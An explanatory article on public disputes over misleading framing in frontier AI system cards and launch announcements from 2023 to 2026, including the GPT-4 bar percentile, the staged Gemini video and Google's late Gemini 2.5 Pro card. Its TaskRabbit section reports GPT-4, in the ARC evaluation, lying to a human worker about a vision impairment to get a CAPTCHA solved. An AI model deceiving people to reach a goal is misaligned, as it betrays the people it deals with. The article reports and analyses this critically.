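# Public disputes over misleading presentation in frontier AI system cards and safety announcements, 2023 to 2026

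## What is a system card, and how can an accurate one mislead?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, what safeguards it added, and which known risks remain. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish system cards; Google usually calls its equivalent a model card. Since 2023, researchers, journalists and watchdog groups have repeatedly accused developers of misleading the public through these documents and the announcements around them. Some of the accusations concern false statements, but many concern texts that leave readers believing something false even though every sentence is true.

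### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card, a record of one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model should attach one. Its nine headings ran from basic details and intended use, through test data and results, to ethical considerations and caveats. They worried mainly that a model can work well for some people and badly for others, so they asked developers to break results down by group. One of their two worked examples was a smile detector. When it judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

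Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading representations of results, "whether intended or unintended", and they also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

A model is also only one part of a product. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one place and help recommend posts in another. Its pilot card therefore explained how Instagram's whole feed-ranking system works. Meta also warned that adding or deleting a single word can invalidate a simplified technical explanation.

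OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is an early system card for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. OpenAI said that model cards and earlier system cards inspired it, and that "system" included things outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card covered twelve areas of risk, from invented facts to weapons, and drew on more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI also said that it had cherry-picked the examples and that the card was not comprehensive.

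By then the documents had grown from one or two pages to 60, according to a contributor to *GPT-4*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages. Even a reviewer who regularly reads these documents admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of that card.

Much of a system card consists of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first covers what the model can do in software engineering, financial analysis and research. It then covers safety: how well the safeguards hold, how the model treats vulnerable users, whether it is honest, how it behaves when it acts on its own, and whether its conduct matches what its makers intended.

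### The launch post and the safety framework

Most people learn about a model from its launch post rather than its system card. The launch post is the announcement, video or briefing that presents the model to the public and contains the headline claims. It is shorter than the card, so it has less room for qualifications. Samadi (2026) compares these types of document in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* and observes that release notes sometimes mention safety but usually lack the evidence one would expect from a system card.

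A third document, the safety framework, underlies the card. It is the developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these voluntary policies to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Samadi recounts, for instance, that OpenAI treated one version of GPT-5 as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra protections under its framework.

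A developer uses its framework to define in advance what would count as dangerous, the system card to report how the new model measured against that definition, and the launch post to summarise the findings for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, reports that Anthropic tested the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, for automating AI research and for high-stakes misbehaviour, and concluded that the model did not go beyond what Anthropic's most capable model could already do. The choice of safeguards depends on conclusions like this, and readers have few ways of finding out if one is misleading.

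### Why outsiders have to take the card's word

Sceptics often cannot check a system card's results by rerunning the tests. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that paying customers cannot select. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others.

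Access to the model does not always help either. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not evaluate it. They could use Fable 5, but its safety filters interfered with the tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When a filter flagged a test question, the tester received either a refusal or an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis received answers from the older model on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, so its score for Fable 5 partly measured Opus 4.8.

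Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, for example, would be dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party inspections, accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and concludes that publishing more cannot close the information gap by itself. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to a separate risk report for part of its reasoning, and the linked version is redacted. A few outside groups do get to test models before release, as the Alignment Research Center did with OpenAI's GPT-4. But most of the public knows only what the developer chose to publish about such tests, so a misplaced emphasis in the card is hard for them to correct using other sources.

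### Misleading with true statements

Deceiving someone with the truth is called paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper studies paltering in negotiations, and one of its examples distinguishes it from related forms of deception.

Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but the seller expects them to be flat next year. If a buyer asks about next year and the seller says sales will grow, the seller is lying. Answering that sales have grown consistently for ten years is paltering, because the statement is true but likely to leave the buyer expecting growth. If the buyer doesn't ask but remarks that sales will surely keep rising, a seller who doesn't correct the remark deceives by silence.

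Honest error is different again, because the speaker believes what they say. System cards contain many such errors. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Several charts had carried the wrong model's name, and one sentence had given the wrong setting for Fable 5's best result on one test. A dated correction deals with ordinary false statements like these.

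Paltering leaves no false statement to correct, and the person who does it tends to judge it less harshly than the person misled. Rogers and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 258 people recruited online imagined a used-car sale. The car had failed to start twice in the past four months, but when asked about engine problems, the seller replied that it had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Participants in the seller's role rated their own ethics at 3.42 on a seven-point scale, while those in the buyer's role rated the seller's at 2.49. In the second experiment, pairs of participants negotiated over a property in a live online chat. Buyers who had dodged a question with a true answer rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8.

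Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records where this paper's data came from. Three of the other four authors say she was not involved in collecting the data for these two experiments, and the fourth does not know.

It takes some care to carry the result over to AI companies. The participants were strangers bargaining over cars and land, and in the car experiment the researchers told the buyers outright that the seller had knowingly held something back, which probably made them harsher. Still, the pattern is a plausible guide to how these disputes go wrong. A developer that has checked each sentence for accuracy feels falsely accused, while the critic is complaining about something else, the net impression. That is what a reasonable reader takes away from the whole communication, headline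 and layout included, as opposed to what each sentence states. (Consumer-protection law has its own tests for when a misleading impression becomes unlawful.)

### Emphasis, missing sections and sparse detail

People who complain about emphasis accept that the developer disclosed an unfavorable fact but object to where it did so. In a hypothetical case, a launch post opens with a model's 99% refusal rate on requests for help with weapons, the developer's best figure yet. A table on page 210 of the card shows that the rate drops to 70% when a user spreads the request over several messages, and that the previous model refused 85% of such requests. Readers of the post will conclude that the new model is harder to misuse, but it is easier to misuse over several messages. The Simula reviewers made this type of complaint about the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, arguing that Anthropic had reported worsening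 safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The developer can always reply that it disclosed the information, but the strength of that reply depends on how many people could be expected to reach page 210.

A card can also mislead by omitting a section, which leaves readers no page to point to. In another invented case, a developer's last three cards each had a chapter on hacking ability, but the fourth leaves it out without explanation. A customer assumes there was nothing to report. In fact, the developer ran the tests, and the model broke into systems that earlier models could not. Strictly speaking, this is silence rather than paltering, but it comes closer to paltering if the developer also describes the card as a full account of its safety testing. A gap that the developer announces is much less of a problem. In 2023 OpenAI stated that GPT-4's ability to handle images was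 outside the scope of its card, so readers had no reason to take the absence as reassurance.

Sparse detail is the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose, in another invented example, that a card includes the sentence "Outside experts tested the model for biological risk and found no serious concerns." The sentence is true, but the experts had only two days and tested a version that refused most of their questions, so they learned mostly about its refusals and very little about its knowledge of biology.

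Most real reports lack that kind of detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside testers, giving 0 for no information on a point, 1 for the minimum and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 on how much access and time they had, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure only disclosure. A report could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why, while a low score means that readers can't tell whether the tests were good. Lacroix, Blay-Fornarino and Mosser (2026) also find that claims in model and system cards are often vague, especially about safety.

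### Five questions to put to a disputed statement

Arguments over these documents go in circles when one side is defending the sentences and the other is attacking the impression. It helps to take the points one at a time:

1. Was the statement literally true?
2. What would an ordinary reader infer from it?
3. Was that inference false?
4. Was the correcting fact available, and where?
5. What did the developer say and change afterwards?

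In the invented launch post about weapons requests, the 99% figure was true, but readers would infer from it that the model had become harder to misuse, which was wrong for persistent users. The table that corrected this impression was public, but deep in a different document. We should then judge the developer by how it responds, because adding the 70% figure to the post the next day is different from replying that the card was accurate.

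Real cases are harder to judge, mostly because it can be unclear what an ordinary reader would infer. The ordinary reader of a launch video is different from that of a 300-page technical document, whose audience includes regulators, journalists, safety researchers and corporate customers. Press coverage after a launch sometimes shows what at least some readers inferred. Without such evidence, fair-minded people may disagree. Whether the inference was false can also stay unresolved for a long time if only the developer has the data needed to settle it.

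Information can be more or less available to readers. A caveat in the same sentence as the claim it qualifies helps them far more than one in an appendix, and a fact that became public only because an outsider uncovered it was not available in any useful sense.

These questions can all be answered from the text, the facts about the model, what readers understood and the public record of the reply, without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking. That helps because evidence of motive rarely comes out, and there may be no single motive to find. If one team runs a test, a second summarises it and a third writes the announcement, the result can be misleading even if each team's work is honest. Readers are misled whether or not anyone intended it, which may be why Mitchell and colleagues put intended and unintended misrepresentation in the same sentence.

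A finding that a statement was accurate but misleading leaves out motive, so it does not show that the developer paltered. When Rogers and colleagues explained paltering to their participants, they described someone who "knowingly" leads another person to a false conclusion. Showing that a developer did this requires evidence of what the company knew and meant, such as an internal message or an earlier draft, which the published card alone will almost never provide.

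## What did critics object to at the 2023 launches of GPT-4 and Gemini?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Google announced its competitor, Gemini, on 6 December. Critics disputed claims from each launch within about a week.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which has the system card attached, describes the model's exam and benchmark results at length but contains little detail about how OpenAI built it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. Citing competition and the safety implications of large models, it left out further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, computing power, make-up of the training data and details of the training method.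 OpenAI planned to share more with third parties who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

One objection was that outsiders could no longer interpret the scores. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, makes this argument about GPT-4's result on the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. If the training data included the questions and answers, a high score might reflect memory more than legal skill. The paper assumes that every past bar question was potentially in GPT-4's training data, and criticizes the documentation for not stating whether anyone checked.

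That last complaint is overstated. OpenAI wrote that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in the training data, and that it had rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. But the broader objection still holds, because nobody outside the company could search the data to confirm this.

Still, OpenAI said that it was withholding details of how it trained GPT-4, so this complaint was about secrecy more than about a false impression. A later review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark scores, safety disclosures and limitations together. Critics disputed particular claims more sharply, and questioned whether people who read those claims would ever see the limitations.

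### The TaskRabbit story

The most retold passage of the system card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. In the card's account of one task, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the results.

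Most people would picture a program that ran into a CAPTCHA, decided on its own to hire someone, and lied to get what it wanted. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay about how the story spread, quotes a later writer who thought it perhaps "most frightening" that the model could hire a human and then lie about it.

Three days after GPT-4's launch, ARC's evaluators, who later became METR, published more information in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell analysed ARC's initial report. Another critic, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, then examined a six-page record of the TaskRabbit test and found that people had arranged much of what happened. ARC initially gave the model only the task of getting a human to open a 2Captcha account and send back the login details. ARC had also supplied a debit card with a $250 balance.

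2Captcha solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and opening an account requires solving one. In the Alignment Research Center's transcript, the model fills in TaskRabbit's form, explaining this requirement to prospective workers and offering $20 for less than an hour's work.

The testers, not GPT-4, came up with the idea of hiring someone, and they paid for it. But the card presents the lie as the product of the model's own reasoning, and what the critic found out about the task and the money does not contradict that.

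The system card omits the instruction and the debit card, which makes GPT-4 look more resourceful than the test showed. Developers are more often accused of the opposite, making a model look safer than it was. Nothing in the system card's account was false, and a careful reader could have guessed some of what it left out. OpenAI listed hiring people through services like TaskRabbit among the tasks that ARC tested. It also reported that the versions ARC tried were ineffective at replicating themselves, and that ARC had not tested the final model.

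### 82% safer, and better at propaganda

OpenAI announced on its website that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. A week later, a test by NewsGuard, which employs journalists to rate news sites, seemed to show the reverse. The results first appeared in the Axios article *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023).

NewsGuard's analysts asked ChatGPT to promote 100 false narratives from the company's database (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, in *Misinformation Monitor*). One prompt requested an article, in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, claiming that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged. In January, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 promoted 80 of the 100 narratives. In March, the GPT-4 version promoted all 100 and attached fewer disclaimers, 23 compared with 51. OpenAI did not answer NewsGuard's emails.

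Both results can be right, because the two organisations tested different things. OpenAI used internal prompts on topics such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and classifiers and people checked the answers for unwanted content. A model can get much better at refusing to explain money laundering without getting any better at refusing to write a fake news story.

NewsGuard's prompts also tested how closely a model follows instructions, and a model that follows them more closely will probably write better propaganda when told to. The Sandy Hook prompt told the chatbot to leave out any evidence against the theory, and the analysts counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot went on to debunk it. In OpenAI's own comparison, human judges who were asked which response better matched what the user wanted chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time.

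The 82% figure is also relative. A fall from 50 bad answers in every 100 to 9 is an 82% drop, and so is a fall from 5 to 0.9. Neither shows how the model does on a particular kind of request, where it could even have got worse.

In the same sentence, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give factual responses. NewsGuard's test is weak evidence about this claim, because asking a chatbot to impersonate a conspiracy theorist doesn't show what it would tell someone who sincerely wants to know whether a vaccine works. Some readers still connected the two, including Popular Science, which also ran its own tests. Its article *OpenAI's newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* called the factuality claim "potentially false".

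But the critics had a point about the phrase "disallowed content". As Arvanitis and colleagues pointed out, OpenAI's usage policies banned using its models for disinformation, so a reader could reasonably assume that the 82% covered it. OpenAI gave only examples of its categories, and outsiders can't tell whether false news stories were among them. OpenAI was much franker in the system card, where it wrote that it expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading content, and that it could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. Someone who read only the announcement would probably have got the wrong impression. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by naming the tested categories next to the percentage.

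When NewsGuard repeated the exercise in August 2023, GPT-4 produced 98 of the 100 narratives and Google's chatbot Bard produced 80. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, had a more favourable result, in which chatbots did better than search engines. However, that comparison covered people looking into false claims rather than asking for new ones.

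### Which test-takers did GPT-4 beat?

In the abstract of its report, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 had passed a mock bar exam and placed in roughly the top tenth of "test takers". The model scored 298 out of 400, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213, which put it near the bottom tenth. The legal technology company Casetext and CodeX, a research centre at Stanford, ran the test for OpenAI. They called the result "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Even NewsGuard's criticism of GPT-4 opened by repeating the 90th percentile figure.

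A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Fast Company Middle East notes that bar results don't come with percentiles, so someone had to estimate GPT-4's from other data. OpenAI said in an appendix that it used the most recent score distributions for each exam. It cited sources for several of them, including the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination, but not for the bar.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, investigated the source of the 90th percentile figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that GPT-4's score is close to the 90th percentile when compared with those of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. But many people in the February group are retaking the exam after failing in July, and these repeat takers score well below candidates overall.

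With other comparison groups the same score looks less impressive:

- Against people who sat a recent July exam, GPT-4 lands at about the 69th percentile, as Tech Brew (2024) reported.
- Against people taking the exam for the first time, Martínez's estimate is the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, in the abstract quoted by Boing Boing (2024).
- Against people who passed and so qualified as lawyers, it is about the 45th overall and the 15th on the written parts. These figures come from the 2023 version of his paper, as summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025).

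The researchers behind the original result rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In a legal education course covered by Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez said the fairest comparison was with first-time bar exam takers, or with successful candidates if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer.

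OpenAI's sentence can be read as true, because people who sit the exam in February are also test takers. But most readers would assume a comparison with ordinary law graduates, not with a group full of people who had already failed once. Against ordinary graduates, GPT-4 was above average but well below the top tenth. Unlike with the 82% claim, reading the whole report would not have corrected the impression, because OpenAI never named the comparison group. An outsider had to identify it. This doesn't cast doubt on the pass itself, since GPT-4's score of 298 exceeds the minimum in every state, which ranges from 260 to 272. The essay results would matter more to a law firm that hoped to use GPT-4 for drafting.

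### The Gemini video

Google promoted Gemini with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* describes a person hiding a ball in a cup, drawing a duck and playing a game with a map, while the model appears to watch, listen and talk with them.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that the demonstration in Google's Gemini video had not happened in real time or by voice. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The voice in the video was reading out prompts that people had typed, according to Olson's column, which Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes.

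This change matters because viewers were impressed largely by how the model seemed to follow a moving scene and work out for itself what the person wanted. Someone who picks out the right frame and types a question about it has already done much of that for the model. TechCrunch concluded that Gemini might be able to do roughly what the video showed, but that it "didn't, and maybe couldn't" do it live.

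Google had told viewers in a disclaimer that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Tom's Hardware reproduces the disclaimer in *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Pixel Envy's writer read the disclaimer and thought the video showed a real session that Google had sped up. Disclosing only two minor edits can easily suggest that there were no major ones, so the disclaimer may have made matters worse.

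Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, replied that the company's developer blog had already explained how it made the demo, MobileSyrup reported. Most people who watched the video would never have seen a blog for developers. At a conference the following Monday, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, said, "The video is completely real," according to Fortune (2023). She added that all the prompts and responses were real and that Google had only shortened parts. Her answer defended the words the model had produced but didn't address the critics' complaint about how the video showed the model producing them.

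### Thirty-two answers against one

Google also claimed to have beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to biology. In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the company wrote that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% and was the first model to exceed the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts. It put the previous best result at 86.4%, a score OpenAI had obtained for GPT-4 using a different method.

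OpenAI had used the usual procedure of showing the model five sample questions with answers, then recording its answer to the next question. Google had Gemini write out its reasoning and answer each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, Google counted the answer they shared. If not, it used a single answer that Gemini gave without written reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to choose how much agreement to require.

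Google's report contains the scores for both models under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini by about 2.8 points |
| The comparison in Google's text | 90.04% (32 attempts) | 86.4% (one answer) | Gemini by about 3.6 points |

The 32-attempt method raised Gemini's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one, so which model scores higher depends on the method. Google's text compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one, which gave Gemini the largest possible lead. The claim that Gemini outperformed human experts also depends on the method, since Gemini scored 83.7% without the 32 attempts, well below the experts' 89.8%.

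Google has a reasonable defence. It printed all four numbers in one table and labelled the methods, so a specialist who looked at the table was not misled. It had also run GPT-4 through the same 32-attempt procedure, and Gemini still scored higher. Researchers also commonly use "state of the art" to mean the best result anyone has reported, by whatever method.

The headline comparison could mislead people who saw nothing else, such as a journalist or a manager choosing between the two products, into thinking Gemini was more likely to answer a question correctly. Customers normally ask a question once and are unlikely to pay for 32 attempts. GPT-4 was ahead on the single-answer scores, but those don't settle which product was better in practice, because ordinary users don't supply five worked examples.

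Google made the same mismatched comparison elsewhere in the report, on a set of college-level questions about images called MMMU. It claimed a lead of more than 5 points over the previous best model by comparing the majority answer from 32 Gemini attempts, which scored 62.4%, with a single attempt by the version of GPT-4 that handles images, which scored 56.8%. With one attempt each, Gemini's lead was 2.6 points.

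Google appears to have made a plain error in describing Gemini's result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It wrote that Gemini had scored 94.4% against a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". According to its own table, Gemini's score was a majority vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-4's 92% came from a five-example prompt. OpenAI had also made an uneven comparison with that 92%. It had included part of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data, as it acknowledged in a note under its table. It compared the result with 58.8%, the best published score for an outside language model prompted with a few worked examples, though it also listed the 87.3% scored by a system tuned for the benchmark.

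Outside researchers soon tried to check Google's numbers, but on a smaller model, Gemini Pro. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) reported MMLU scores for Pro slightly below the ones Google had published. Pro also trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo in a few subjects, including marketing and abstract algebra, and chose the last option, D, far too often.

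## What happens when a model ships without its safety report?

In 2023, critics complained about things that OpenAI and Google had written or filmed. By 2025, they were often complaining about missing safety reports. A developer would release a new model with a confident launch post, but the safety report would arrive weeks later, be very short, or never appear. The most prominent of these disputes was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when critics accused Google of breaking its word to governments.

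### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety tests the company ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It should also cover the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

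The words "within scope" limit the commitments to models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, a restriction that Ee and O'Brien singled out as notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company whose new model ranks second to a competitor's therefore owes no report. The sixth commitment also has no deadline. The document's introduction comes closer to setting one, since it describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public and includes publishing test results in that duty. But the introduction is not one of the numbered commitments, and VentureBeat pointed out at the time that nobody could enforce any of them.

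Sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the text, which the AI policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promise to assess risks before deploying a model, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments.

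The Seoul text makes a looser promise of "public transparency" about risk assessments. A company may withhold details that would increase ris, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. TIME later wrote that the signatories had pledged to "publicly report" their risk assessments too, which makes the promise sound firmer than it was. The Seoul text covers more models than the White House one, since a model only has to match the most advanced systems to count as frontier AI. It doesn't set a publication date either.

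Taken literally, both promises allow a company to publish its report months after a launch. Few people outside the companies are likely to have understood them that way, because a report is most useful at release, when people are deciding whether to use the model or worry about it. A company that wanted two months to publish could also have asked for that. However, a same-day deadline might lead a developer to rush its tests or run fewer of them, and governments that wanted such a deadline could have included it.

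### Twenty-two days without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which implied that the White House commitments covered it. The newsletter Transformer noted that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety" and came without a system card. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Google's model was better than theirs, it might be even closer, and without a system card outsiders could not tell whether Google had checked.

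On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published the report a week later. They had also asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, but the spokesperson did not answer that question in the statement.

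On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because Google was releasing an experimental model in a limited way to collect feedback and improve it. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card once the model was ready for its production launch. TIME compared this explanation with Google's decision a few days earlier to give the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it into more hands "asap".

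Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April and was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. A full page of benchmark scores compares the model with its competitors. The safety results are five automated scores for everyday matters such as breaking content rules and the tone of refusals. Google gave these only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, skipping the 2.0 generation, so they don't show how often the new model broke the rules. Google said it had also run tests under its safety framework, but gave no results from them. It promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

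Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation" for Google's top model. He thought the results might be missing because Google had released the model before it finished testing, and might still not have finished. Or Google might have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also includes Google's response. The company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It said that the model was still a preview, and that it would publish a more detailed technical report, which it would do "once per model family", when it made the final version generally available.

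Google's plan has some merit. Models in a family have a lot in common, and a preview can change before its final release, so a long report on each version would be repetitive and quickly go out of date. Bankston objected that a model adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the one it came from. If the only full report covers the family as a whole, the riskiest model might get the least attention.

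### What the tests had found

Google added the missing results on 28 April, more than a month after the release, in what TIME described as a 17-page update. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model.

Google's safety framework sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", and places an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore tests at regular intervals and after unusual jumps in ability. Google wrote in the May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that tests on Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

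That turned out to be right, but by a smaller margin than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a critical level in any area, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google wrote that its models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and it began testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. On one set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy problems, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On weapons, Google judged that the model might lower some barriers for people with few resources, but could not reliably get them past the most difficult steps.

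The two editions of the card don't settle whether Bankston's suspicion was right. In April Google wrote that it had run its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. In the May edition, Google dropped that phrase from the sentence and put the framework tests in their own section, whose summary gives results but no dates. The change may be ordinary editing, but a reader of the May card can't tell whether Google knew about the cyber alert when it released the model to the public.

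The new edition also revised some of the April scores. In April, Google had reported that the model improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro by 4.2 points in handling images safely. In May, it reported a 0.8-point improvement for the same March version because it had changed the tests, which it disclosed.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the promised report on the whole model family, came out in late June, about three months after people could first use the model.

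### Who tested the model, and when?

The dispute returned on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter with the signatures of 60 UK parliamentarians. They included Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. (PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, among them members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.)

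The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust", based mainly on the company's promise in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each release which governments and outside groups tested the model and when.

Part of their account was unfair to Google. They wrote that a month after the release "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared, but the card came out after three weeks and the much longer update after about a month. They were right that it contained little about outside testing. In the section on weapons, Google mentioned external testers without naming them and reported only its own results.

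Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks as part of the development process, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

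Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March, when the public already had the model. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. Most readers of Google's statement would conclude that the institute had examined the model before its release. Google can defend the wording because it was still developing the 2.5 models after March, but Fortune's report of the statement didn't give the timing.

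Late access did not in itself break the Seoul promises. Signatories agreed only that they "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text doesn't require them to let a government test a model before release. It is less clear whether Google broke the promise to explain who was involved. Google named the testers five months after the release, and the text sets no deadline. But in April it had left journalists' direct questions about government testing unanswered, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

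### Other late, short and missing reports

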